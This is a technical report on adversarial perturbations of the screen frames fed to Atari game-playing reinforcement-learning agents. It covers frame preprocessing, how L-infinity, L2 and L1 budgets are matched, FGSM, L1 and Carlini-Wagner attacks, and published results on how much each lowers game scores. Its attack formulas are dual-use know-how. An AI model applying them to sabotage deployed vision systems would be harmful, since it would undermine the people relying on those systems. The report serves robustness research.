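# Perturbation norms, budgets and iterative steps in adversarial attacks on Atari frames

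## What does an Atari agent see, and what may an attacker change?

An adversarial attack on a game-playing agent is a small, computed change to the images the agent receives, chosen to make it play badly. The agents here are neural networks that play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, from the screen image. They learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with the game's points as the reward. Researchers run the games in an emulator, the Arcade Learning Environment, which hundreds of papers had already used by 2017, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues report in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). Huang, Papernot and colleagues say in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) that they were the first to attack trained agents during play. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists changes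 to an agent's observations among the most heavily studied attacks on such systems.

An attacker with no limit could blank the screen, so every experiment sets a budget, which most papers write as epsilon. Epsilon is hard to interpret without knowing which array of values the attacker changes, and that array is not the picture on the television.

### From the console to the network

The emulator produces 60 colour frames a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide, using a palette of 128 colours. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one frame contains 100,800 numbers. Most Atari agents reduce this input through a series of steps that dates back to DeepMind's learning system, the deep Q-network (DQN). Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described these steps in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2015).

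The Atari console could show only a few moving objects at once, so some games drew certain objects on even frames and the rest on odd ones. Televisions of the time hid this because their phosphors faded slowly, as Machado and colleagues explain. A network that received a single frame would miss some of the objects, so the first preprocessing step takes, for each pixel and colour, the larger of the values in the current frame and the previous one.

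The preprocessing then discards colour and keeps only luminance, a weighted sum of the three colour values that approximates brightness. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on Atari games with rare rewards, gives the standard weighting as Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. A brick-red pixel with values 200, 72 and 72 becomes a grey of about 110. The preprocessing next shrinks the grey image to 84 by 84, or 7,056 values, so each new pixel stands for nearly five old ones. Finally, it divides each value by 255, the largest an 8-bit pixel can take, to produce a preprocessed frame with values between 0 and 1. The brick-red pixel ends up at 0.43.

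One preprocessed frame shows where the ball in Pong is but not which way it is moving. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this missing velocity as the reason for stacking frames. The network receives the last four preprocessed frames as a single input of 4 × 7,056 = 28,224 values.

The agent also picks an action only once every four emulator frames, and the emulator repeats that action for all four, which makes 15 decisions a second. Published descriptions of this confused enough people that danieltakeshi (2016) explained it with screenshots in *frame skipping and preprocessing for deep q networks on atari 2600 games*. Successive stacks overlap. If one decision uses preprocessed frames 1 to 4, the next uses 2 to 5, so each preprocessed frame stays in the input for four decisions in a row. A stack spans 16 emulator frames (*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning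 Algorithms*, 2019), or about a quarter of a second. Only eight of the 16 affect the stack, because the maximum is taken over the last two of every four.

"Standard preprocessing" varies between implementations. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the first DQN paper, describes shrinking the screen to 110 by 84 and cropping a square from it, but does not mention taking a maximum over two frames. The current code in Gymnasium, an open-source library for running reinforcement learning environments, converts to grey before it takes the maximum, the reverse of the 2015 order. The order can change the result when an object flickers. If a pixel is pure red (200, 0, 0) in one frame and pure green (0, 200, 0) in the next, the 2015 order combines them into (200, 200, 0), which becomes a grey of 177, while the Gymnasium order converts them to greys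 of 60 and 117 and keeps 117. Gymnasium also does not divide by 255 by default, so its frames contain whole numbers from 0 to 255 and any rescaling happens later.

### From the input to an action and a score

A DQN passes the stack through several layers and outputs one Q-value for each legal action, of which there are between 4 and 18 in the games of the 2015 paper. A Q-value is an estimate of the future reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Mnih and colleagues give an example from Pong. While the ball is still on its way, every action has a value of about 0.7. A little later, when the agent has to move its paddle up to meet the ball, the value of "up" stays high while that of "down" drops to −0.9, because moving down would lose the point.

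Other agents output probabilities directly. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known early example, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). Its network has two outputs on top of shared layers. One estimates how good the current position is and is used only in training. The other is a policy, which gives each action a score z and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b. The agent then draws its action at random using these probabilities, so the same stack of frames can lead to different moves.

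Attack papers mostly judge the damage by the return, the total undiscounted game score in one episode. In Pong it runs from −21, when the agent loses every point, to +21. Agents usually train on a slightly different quantity. The 2015 DQN discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per decision, so a point 100 decisions away counted for about 0.37, and it clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. Machado and colleagues note that agents judged on the undiscounted score still tend to do better when they maximise the discounted sum, because discounting discourages them from putting off scoring.

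Stable-Baselines3's preprocessing package, *Atari Wrappers*, clips rewards and ends the episode when a life is lost by default. A sum of rewards recorded after those steps is therefore a clipped score for one life, not the score for a full game. Because the emulator is deterministic, experimenters add randomness and average over episodes. The 2015 evaluation replaced 5 per cent of the agent's moves with random ones, and Huang and colleagues averaged ten episodes for each return they reported.

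### The attack

Most of this literature assumes that the agent's weights are fixed after training and that the attacker knows both the weights and the architecture. This is a "white-box" attack; a black-box attacker lacks this information and has to compute the perturbation on a substitute network. At each decision, the preprocessing builds the stack x, and the attacker computes a perturbation η, an array of 28,224 numbers, and adds it to x. The network receives x + η and outputs an action, which the emulator carries out in the real game, whose state the attacker has not changed.

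Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this setup in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An adversary ν replaces the true state s with ν(s), and the agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the game's next state still depends on s. The adversary must choose ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), and they note that the problem can become trivial without such a set. On Atari, B(s) normally contains every input whose distance from the clean input is within the budget.

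Because the game itself stays intact, a perturbation can lower the score only by changing the agent's actions. If a DQN's highest Q-value still belongs to the same action, the perturbation has no effect on play, however odd the image looks. A changed action affects all later frames, because the game continues with the paddle, for example, in a different place. For a policy that samples its actions, even a partial shift in the probabilities does some harm on average.

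An attacker needs access to the agent's own software to add numbers to the network's input. The 2025 survey calls it more realistic to attack the observations that the environment supplies.

### The gradient and the loss

To find a harmful perturbation the attacker borrows the machinery of training. Training computes how a loss, a number that measures error, changes with each weight, and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how a loss J changes with each input value. The resulting list of 28,224 slopes is the input gradient g. For small changes,

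J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + g₂₈₂₂₄η₂₈₂₂₄.

If a pixel's slope is 2, brightening it by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. A single pixel rarely changes the loss much, but the input has 28,224 values. If their slopes average only 0.01 in size and the attacker moves each value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss, the estimated total increase is 28,224 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 2.8. This estimate treats the network as linear near x, although it is not. Huang and colleagues say the approximation works because deep networks often learn functions made of surprisingly large linear pieces.

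The usual loss is the cross-entropy J = −log p(a*), where a* is the action the agent would have taken without the attack. Raising J lowers the probability of a* but doesn't favour any particular replacement, so the attack is untargeted.

With A3C the probabilities are there to be used. A DQN has none: it puts all its weight on the top action, and a tiny change to the input almost never alters which action that is, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues got round this by applying a softmax to the Q-values for the purpose of computing the attack, while the agent itself went on choosing the maximum. The Pong values above show what that gives. With just two actions, "up" at 0.7 and "down" at −0.9, the softmax assigns "up" a probability of 0.83, and the loss is 0.18. The slope of the loss with respect to any pixel is then

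0.17 × (slope of Q(down) − slope of Q(up)).

A step along the gradient therefore raises the value of the wrong move and lowers the value of the right one. Once the two values cross, at a loss of 0.69, the paddle moves the wrong way.

This loss is an imperfect proxy for the attacker's goal. It assumes, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, that the agent's preferred action is a good one; changing a poor agent's action might help it. The loss also ignores timing. When the ball in Pong is far away and every action is worth about 0.7, forcing a different action barely harms the agent, yet the loss can rise as much as when a point is at stake. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticize gradient-based attacks that consider one decision at a time for this shortsightedness. They train a separate network to produce perturbations that account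 for future reward, and still limit the size of each perturbation.

### Measuring a perturbation

Three norms are commonly used to measure that size. A norm is a rule that turns an array of changes into one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change anywhere in the array. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, as with ordinary distance. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

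For an input of four pixels, the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0.12) has an L-infinity norm of 0.12. Its L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0 + 0.0144) = √0.0169 = 0.13, and its L1 norm is 0.03 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.19. The table compares it with a second perturbation that spreads its changes evenly.

| Norm | (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0.12) | (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.12 | 0.05 |
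| L2 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| L1 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The even perturbation is less than half the size of the other when measured by L-infinity, but slightly larger when measured by L1. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel, as long as no pixel changes much, while an L1 budget allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest barely change.

### What an experimenter has to fix

The attacker's task, as He and colleagues write it for a general norm, is to find the perturbation that makes the loss largest among all those whose norm is at most epsilon. Attacking an Atari agent also requires several decisions that the formula doesn't show. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, complain that studies of attacks on reinforcement learning still differ so much in their attack settings, budgets, metrics and reporting that results are hard to reproduce or compare.

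The experimenter must first choose a norm and a budget size, and the size has no meaning without a value scale. An L-infinity budget of 0.01 allows a change of about two and a half grey levels out of 255 if values run from 0 to 1, but only a hundredth of a level if they run from 0 to 255. The experimenter must also decide whether the budget applies to the colour screen, which has 100,800 values, or to the shrunken greyscale version, and how many frames it covers. An attacker may perturb the whole stack afresh at every decision or only the newest frame.

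The last settings are the number of gradient steps and the length of each. The software library that Mohan and colleagues released uses an L-infinity budget for agents with discrete actions, and its iterative attack takes ten steps of one tenth of the budget each. They tested the library on a lunar-landing task and a driving task, not on Atari. Starting from the clean input, these steps can move a pixel by the full budget only if all ten push it in the same direction.

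## How are L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets set, and which lowers the return most?

An L-infinity budget of 0.001 lets an attacker change all 28,224 values in the frame stack by 0.001 each, while an L1 budget of 0.001 allows only one change of that size. Comparing the harm done under each norm therefore requires a rule for which budgets count as equal, and much of the answer depends on that rule. Huang and colleagues adopted one for their 2017 experiments and found that L1 attacks lowered the return most.

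### The best single step under each norm

Under each norm, the attacker chooses the perturbation η that maximizes the linear estimate of the increase in loss, g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + …, within the budget.

Under an L-infinity budget ε, each value can move by up to ε regardless of what happens to the others. The attacker therefore moves every value by the full ε, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative:

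η = ε · sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced for image classifiers in 2015. The estimated gain in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Values with steep and shallow slopes change by the same amount.

An L2 budget makes large changes expensive, because it counts their squares. The sum g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … equals the length of g times the length of η times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when η points the same way as g. With an L2 budget of B, the best step is

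η = B · g / ‖g‖₂,

where ‖g‖₂ is the L2 norm of the gradient. Each value now changes in proportion to its slope, and the gain is B‖g‖₂.

Under an L1 budget, a change of 0.01 uses the same share of the budget whichever input value the attacker changes, so the best attack puts the whole budget into the value with the steepest slope. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) derives the L-infinity, L2 and L1 steps from one formula. For a general norm Lp, the size of the best change to input i is proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p − 1)), where gᵢ is the slope for that input. At p = 2 the power is 1, which gives the L2 step. As p grows towards infinity, the power shrinks to 0 and every input with a nonzero slope changes by the same amount. As p falls towards 1, the power grows without limit and the input with the steepest slope gets the whole budget.

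That last step is impossible on an Atari frame because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues instead push the input with the steepest slope to 0 or 1, whichever raises the loss, then repeat with the next steepest until the budget runs out. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, later proved that this is the optimal step for a linear loss when every value must stay between 0 and 1.

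### One epsilon, three budgets

Huang and colleagues matched the budgets by measuring, in each norm, a perturbation that moves every input by exactly ε. For d inputs, its L-infinity norm is ε, its L2 norm is √(dε²) = ε√d, and its L1 norm is εd. They used these values as the budgets, so a single ε sets all three.

For a full stack, d is 28,224 and its square root is 168. The second row of the table uses an L-infinity budget of 1/255, or one grey level, as Zhang and colleagues did on four Atari games in 2020.

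| ε | L-infinity budget | L2 budget | L1 budget | Inputs an L1 attacker can switch from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.168 | 28.2 | 28 |
| 1/255 | 0.0039 | 0.659 | 110.7 | 110 |

Changing one input from black to white adds 1 to the L1 norm, so an L1 budget of εd lets an attacker fully switch a fraction ε of all inputs. At ε = 0.001, that is one input in a thousand, or about seven in each of the four frames. The matching L2 budget of 0.168 is too small to switch even one pixel, since it can change a single pixel by at most about 43 grey levels out of 255.

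*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) applies the same rule to image classifiers in the general form ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p), where d is the number of input dimensions. It does so because the Lp norm of a perturbation grows in proportion to d^(1/p) when the typical size of the changes is fixed. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) uses the L2 version to convert an L-infinity budget of 3/255 on a 224 by 224 colour image into an L2 budget of about 5.

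Suppose an input has four pixels, the gradient is (4, −2, 2, 1) and ε is 0.1. The rule then gives budgets of 0.1 for L-infinity, 0.1 × √4 = 0.2 for L2 and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for L1.

| Norm | Budget | Best step | Estimated gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| L2 | 0.2 | (0.16, −0.08, 0.08, 0.04) | 1.0 |
| L1 | 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1.6 |

### Why the L1 attacker starts ahead

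The order of the gains in that table follows from the matching rule, under which every perturbation within the L-infinity budget is also within the L2 budget, and every perturbation within the L2 budget is also within the L1 budget.

The first half follows from adding up squares. If no input moves by more than ε, each squared change is at most ε², the d squares sum to at most dε², and the L2 norm is at most ε√d. The second half follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the L1 norm of d numbers to √d times their L2 norm. If the L2 norm is at most ε√d, the L1 norm is therefore at most √d × ε√d = εd. The boundaries of the three regions touch only at perturbations that move every input by exactly ε.

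The estimated gains follow the same order. The L-infinity gain is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, or εd times their mean. The L2 gain is εd times their root mean square, and the L1 gain is εd times the largest absolute slope, provided the steepest pixel can change by the full L1 budget. The mean absolute slope is never larger than the root mean square, which is never larger than the maximum. In the four-pixel example, εd is 0.4, and the mean, root mean square and maximum are 2.25, 2.5 and 4.

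The damage is equal under all three norms only if every slope has the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues likewise point out that the damage is similar in every norm when the entries of the gradient have similar magnitudes. The advantage of L1 on a linear loss therefore comes entirely from differences in the sizes of the slopes.

An optimal L1 attacker is thus never weaker than an optimal L2 or L-infinity attacker with the same ε, because it can always use the same perturbation. This holds for the loss at one decision, and for the return over an episode if the attacker plans the whole episode perfectly. It need not hold for single-step attacks, which rely on the linear approximation. At ε = 0.001, L-infinity FGSM moves each pixel by 0.001, and the network may well be nearly linear over that range. The L1 step can move a pixel a thousand times as far, and the gradient at the clean input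 may be a poor guide to the loss at that distance.

In practice, an attack sometimes does better when fewer perturbations are allowed. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran L1 attacks on image classifiers with and without an extra cap on how far any one value could move. The cap only rules out perturbations, yet one attack on a vision transformer succeeded on 67.3 per cent of images with the cap and 63.5 per cent without it. They attribute such reversals to the optimiser, which can search a smaller region better than a large one in a finite number of steps.

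### What the range from 0 to 1 changes

Restricting pixel values to between 0 and 1 leaves the three regions nested, because it excludes the same perturbations from all three. It does change the best step for each norm, and the L1 step changes most.

If the first pixel in the four-pixel example starts at 0.8, it can rise by only 0.2. The L1 attacker uses half its budget on that pixel, for a gain of 0.8, and the other half on a pixel with a slope of size 2, for a gain of 0.4. Its total gain falls from 1.6 to 1.2. The L-infinity and L2 attackers lose nothing if the remaining pixels can change as much as their attacks require.

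Because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the L1 attack on a full stack spreads over more pixels. A brick-red pixel with a preprocessed value of 0.43 can brighten by at most 0.57 or darken by at most 0.43. If all the inputs with the steepest gradients had this value, a budget of 28.2 would brighten about 50 of them to white or darken about 66 to black. Croce and Hein calculated that when input values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best step for a budget of practical size changes on average more than twice as many values as the budget, which here means more than 56.

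Clipping also weakens FGSM. A black pixel cannot get darker, so the clipped attack leaves it unchanged wherever its slope is negative. In a game with a largely black screen, this could remove up to about half of the changes if negative slopes are as common there as positive ones. The L-infinity and L2 formulas that Huang and colleagues print contain no clipping, while their L1 step is designed to keep pixels within the valid range. If their experiments followed the formulas exactly, the comparison slightly favoured L-infinity and L2, which still lowered the return less than L1.

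An attacker wastes part of the budget by ignoring the valid pixel range while choosing the perturbation and clipping it afterwards. Croce and Hein found this flaw in two earlier iterative L1 attacks on image classifiers, and correcting it made the attacks stronger in almost every case. Shirian and colleagues saw a much larger effect with their cap, as attacks that stayed within the cap at every step succeeded up to 88 percentage points more often than attacks clipped at the end.

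### The 2017 experiment

Huang and colleagues attacked agents playing Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a method that limits how far each training update can shift the policy. All the agents had the same small network, with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 256 units.

For each of the twelve combinations of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80 per cent of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, yielded only one. They then attacked the policies at several values of ε in each of the three norms, running ten episodes (rollouts) for each result.

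L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks all lowered the returns of DQN, TRPO and A3C agents. In many cases the L-infinity attack at ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more, although it changes each pixel by only about a quarter of a grey level, which would be lost if the frame were stored as an 8-bit image. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially to L-infinity attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, while TRPO and A3C agents were more resistant. At equal ε, the L1 attacks caused the largest drops.

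Huang and colleagues present the returns as curves, without a table, and the only drop they quantify in the text is the halving at 0.001. Each curve is based on at most three policies. The broad ranking of the norms is more credible than any single point on the curves because they report it for four games and three training methods, but they give no error estimate for the gap between norms.

Two illustrations from Pong show how the L-infinity and L1 attacks differ. In both, a DQN agent chooses a good move on the clean input and misses the ball after the attack. The L-infinity perturbation is a faint pattern across the whole image, while the L1 perturbation adds a false ball below the real one. At ε = 0.001, the L1 budget is enough to change about seven pixels by their full range in every frame of the stack, so a false ball two or three pixels in size would fit easily.

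The false ball may also explain why L1 attacks transferred well between policies. In Huang and colleagues' black-box attacks, the attacker computed perturbations on a substitute network, which was another trained policy. These attacks did less damage than attacks with full access, and less still when a different algorithm had trained the substitute. L1 attacks were the exception, because in most combinations of game and algorithm they did nearly as much harm when computed on a policy from another algorithm. A faint pattern probably relies on peculiarities of one network's weights, whereas a second ball could mislead any agent that has learned to follow the ball. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

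### How much of the L1 result comes from the matching rule?

The ranking alone is weak evidence that L1 attacks are more dangerous, because the rule gives the L1 attacker every option that the others have and many more. Suppose, for illustration, that the gradient's 28,224 slopes follow a bell curve centred on zero and have an average size of 0.01. At ε = 0.001, the L-infinity step then raises the loss by about 0.28, the L2 step by about 0.35, and the L1 step by about 1.26 if its 28 pixels all have room for a full switch. In the earlier Pong example, the loss had to rise by 0.51 before the paddle moved the wrong way, so by this estimate only the L1 attack would succeed.

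With this gradient, an L1 attacker would need to switch only about six pixels to equal FGSM's gain, and the matching rule allows 28. Slopes in a real network are probably less even than a bell curve, with steep ones near the ball and the paddle, which would increase L1's advantage.

Other rules for matching budgets give other rankings. In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, Croce and Hein use an L1 budget of 12 and describe 0.5 and 8/255 as the standard budgets for L2 and L-infinity. The rule Huang and colleagues used in the Atari experiment would turn 8/255 into an L2 budget of 1.74 and an L1 budget of 96, about eight times the L1 budget Croce and Hein use. The next table applies the proportions between the CIFAR-10 budgets to the made-up gradient. In its last row, the L1 step is shrunk, without changing which pixels it alters, until all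 three perturbations have an L2 norm of 0.168.

| Matching rule | L-infinity gain | L2 gain | L1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.26 |
| Proportions usual for CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Equal L2 norm | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

The L1 attack ranks first under one matching rule, second under another and last under the third, so changing the rule alone can reverse the order. These rankings are estimates from a linear loss and an invented gradient, so they don't predict returns.

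Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a second argument for the rule, which is that it keeps the ratio of signal to noise constant across norms when both are measured by their L2 norm. This holds for perturbations that spread evenly over the input, but not for the 28 full switches in the last row. Their L2 norm is about 5.3, which is 32 times the matched L2 budget.

An experimenter could instead allow each attacker to alter the same number of inputs. FGSM alters nearly all of them and the L1 step a few dozen, so an L-infinity attacker restricted to 28 inputs at 0.001 each would achieve almost nothing. But a pixel count doesn't limit how far each pixel moves, and without such a limit the difference between the norms disappears, because every attacker would make the same full switches. A pixel count is closely related to an L1 budget because, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple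 Perturbation Models* (2019) points out, any perturbation that alters at most k inputs lies within an L1 budget of k, provided that no value moves by more than 1. Attacks designed around a pixel count can work with very few changes. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) report a significant loss of performance in all four of the Breakout policies they tested after altering 0.01 per cent of the input, a tenth of the share that an L1 attacker can switch at ε = 0.001.

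Huang and colleagues recommend the L1 attack only where the changes need not be imperceptible. Twenty-eight white dots on a dark frame are easy to see, while a change of a quarter of a grey level is invisible. Making both attacks equally hard to notice would require a much smaller L1 budget, but no norm can determine how much smaller. According to *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), a norm can measure visibility only if every barely noticeable change to a given image has the same size in that norm. Two patterns that alter the same number of pixels by the same amount would then have to become noticeable at the same strength. This is hard to believe in Pong, where seven white pixels in a clump look like a ball and seven scattered ones look like specks of dirt, even though both patterns have equal L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms if the background is uniform. *Exploring Sparsity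 and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also calls the relationship between pixel norms and human perception "not straightforward".

An L1 attack may not need such conspicuous changes. Shirian and colleagues tested three L1 attacks on six combinations of classifier and image set, 18 settings in all. For each setting, they looked for the tightest cap on the change to any one value that kept at least 95 per cent of the attack's original success. A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18, and the median attack kept 97 per cent of its success at the selected cap. The largest change to any value fell by a median of 80 per cent, as the attacks spread the same budget over more pixels. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, the capped images at selected settings were also closer to the originals on two learned measures of visual similarity. Results were more varied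 for classifiers trained on attacked images.

The made-up gradient gives a similar result. With a cap of 32/255 per pixel, a budget of 28.2 allows about 225 changes instead of 28, and the estimated gain falls only from 1.26 to 1.05. An L1 attacker on Atari might therefore do most of the same damage without turning any pixel white. Nobody appears to have tried this on Atari agents, and a false ball might not work if it were only 32 grey levels brighter than its background.

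### Comparisons since 2017

Most later work on Atari chooses one norm in advance, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the three-way comparison. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the convention of using L-infinity for tasks with image input, such as the Arcade Learning Environment, and L2 for tasks whose input is a list of physical quantities. There are exceptions, such as He and colleagues (2026), who use an L2 budget in experiments that include Atari.

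*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) comes closest to a direct comparison, with one-step attacks under both L-infinity and L2. Its attackers can watch an agent play but have no access to its weights or its game, and they compute perturbations on a substitute network trained on a related task, such as predicting the next frame. To show the two kinds of perturbation side by side on Pong, the paper pairs an L-infinity budget of 0.03 with an L2 budget of 2.4. The 2017 rule would give an L2 budget of 0.03 × 168 = 5.04 for a full stack, or 2.52 for a single frame of 7,056 values, which is close to the paper's figure. For the same L-infinity budget, the two papers' L2 budgets therefore differ by about a factor of two.

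Recent evidence on whether concentrated changes do more harm comes from environments other than Atari. *CIVA* (2026) attacks agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with image input, under an L-infinity budget. Its perturbations concentrate on a few regions that matter for the task. They tied for the largest drop in reward among the attacks compared and were the least visible. All the attacks had the same kind of budget, so comparing them does not require converting between norms. The result suggests that the location of the change matters even when every pixel has the same limit.

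Mohan and colleagues found the opposite on their lunar-landing task, where the weakest attack they tried altered only the two most influential inputs. They attribute this to its limited coverage. The lander's input has eight values, while an Atari stack has 28,224, so the two experiments hardly contradict each other.

Almost all of this concerns agents with ordinary training. The ranking of norms could change for an agent trained on attacked frames, because resistance to one norm can come at the expense of another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for a simple classification problem in which one input agrees strongly with the correct answer and many others agree with it only slightly. A classifier that relies on the strong input withstands small changes to all the inputs, but a large change to that input defeats it. Adding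 up the weak inputs instead protects the classifier from a single large change but leaves it vulnerable to a tiny shift in all of them. No classifier for this problem can resist both an L-infinity and an L1 attacker better than one that always gives the same answer.

A Pong agent that steers by the few bright pixels of the ball resembles the first classifier. Training it against L-infinity attacks might make it rely more on those pixels and leave it more vulnerable to a false ball. Tramèr and Boneh found a milder version of the conflict on photographs and handwritten digits. Networks trained against several kinds of attack at once usually made 5 to 10 per cent more errors than networks trained against one kind.

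## What do attacks show that seek the smallest change or alter only a few pixels?

The 2017 experiments fixed a budget and measured how far the return fell. An experimenter can instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's action. This gives a perturbation size for each decision rather than a return for each budget, and the sizes can vary greatly within a single game.

Suppose a DQN is linear near the current stack, and call the difference between its highest and second-highest Q-values the gap. If the gap's gradient has L2 norm G, the smallest L2 perturbation that closes the gap has size gap / G. In the earlier Pong example, the gap is 0.7 − (−0.9) = 1.6 when the paddle has to move up to meet the ball, so if G is 4, the attacker needs a perturbation of size 0.4. While the ball is far away, all actions are worth about 0.7 and the gap might be only 0.01, so with the same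 G, a perturbation of size 0.0025 is enough. A fixed L2 budget of 0.168, which corresponds to ε = 0.001 under the 2017 matching rule, is less than half of what the attacker needs in the first case and 67 times what the attacker needs in the second.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The best-known attack of this second kind comes from Carlini and Wagner, who designed it for image classifiers in 2017. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as the search for a perturbation that minimises its own size plus a weighted penalty. In this report's notation, the attacker minimises

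‖η‖₂ + c · f(x + η),

where f penalises failure to change the action and c sets how much that failure matters. (The original squares the L2 norm.) For an untargeted attack on a DQN, the penalty is

f = max(Q(a*) − highest other Q-value, −k),

with a* the action that the agent prefers on the clean input. If k is 0, the penalty equals the remaining gap and reaches zero when another action draws level. A positive k makes the attacker continue until the wrong action leads by k.

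In the linear example, each unit of L2 size adds 1 to the attacker's objective and narrows the gap by 4, which lowers the weighted penalty by 4c. The best choice is no perturbation if c is below 0.25, and closing the gap completely, at size 0.4, if c is above 0.25. The attacker therefore tries several values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that works.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each attacked pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for any number w, and search over w instead of the pixel value. For example, w = −0.14 gives 0.43, the brick-red pixel's value.

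Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, writes the attack for a DQN as a search for the nearest input with a different top action, with epsilon only as an outer limit on the search. Most perturbations could be far smaller than that limit, so no single epsilon describes the result. A useful description would give the spread of perturbation sizes over an episode.

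### What the smallest change does to the return

A small perturbation that changes the agent's action may lower its return only slightly, because the decisions that take the smallest perturbation to change are often those where the choice of action hardly matters. In *PGN*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with FGSM and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which replaces FGSM's single step with many smaller ones. They attacked four DQN agents at every decision and averaged the return over ten episodes.

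They describe the size of the perturbations by two related measures. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared change per value, so for an input of d values it equals the squared L2 norm divided by d. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(peak² / MSE).

The peak is the largest possible pixel value, which is 1 for preprocessed frames. A higher PSNR means a smaller perturbation, and each 10 dB increase means the MSE is ten times smaller. The table gives the return under each attack, with the PSNR in brackets.

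| Game | No attack | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −17.5 (10.7 dB) | −21 (6.1 dB) | −21 (7.2 dB) |
| MsPacman | 2,155 | 982 (11.4 dB) | 519 (10.9 dB) | 222 (8.1 dB) |
| Space Invaders | 719 | 465.5 (24.2 dB) | 258.5 (18.0 dB) | 179 (9.6 dB) |
| Qbert | 5,460 | 520 (14.9 dB) | 225 (13.2 dB) | 35 (9.2 dB) |

The Carlini-Wagner attack did the least harm and had the highest PSNR in every game. This mostly confirms that larger perturbations do more damage. It doesn't show which attack does the most damage at a given perturbation size, because no two attacks used the same size.

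The budgets are also hard to reconstruct. The paper gives FGSM an epsilon of 0.1 and runs the other two attacks for 50 iterations each, but it gives no epsilon for PGD. Its discussion of the sample images mentions an L2 limit of 0.1 on every perturbation. Neither the epsilon nor the L2 limit fits the printed PSNRs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, FGSM with an epsilon of 0.1 has an MSE of at most 0.01 and so a PSNR of at least 20 decibels, but the printed values run from 6 to 18. An L2 limit of 0.1 on a full stack of frames would give at least 64 decibels. The 6.1 decibels printed for Pong would mean a typical change of half the range from black to white. A different value scale or peak in the calculation might explain the mismatch, but the PSNRs can support a ranking at best.

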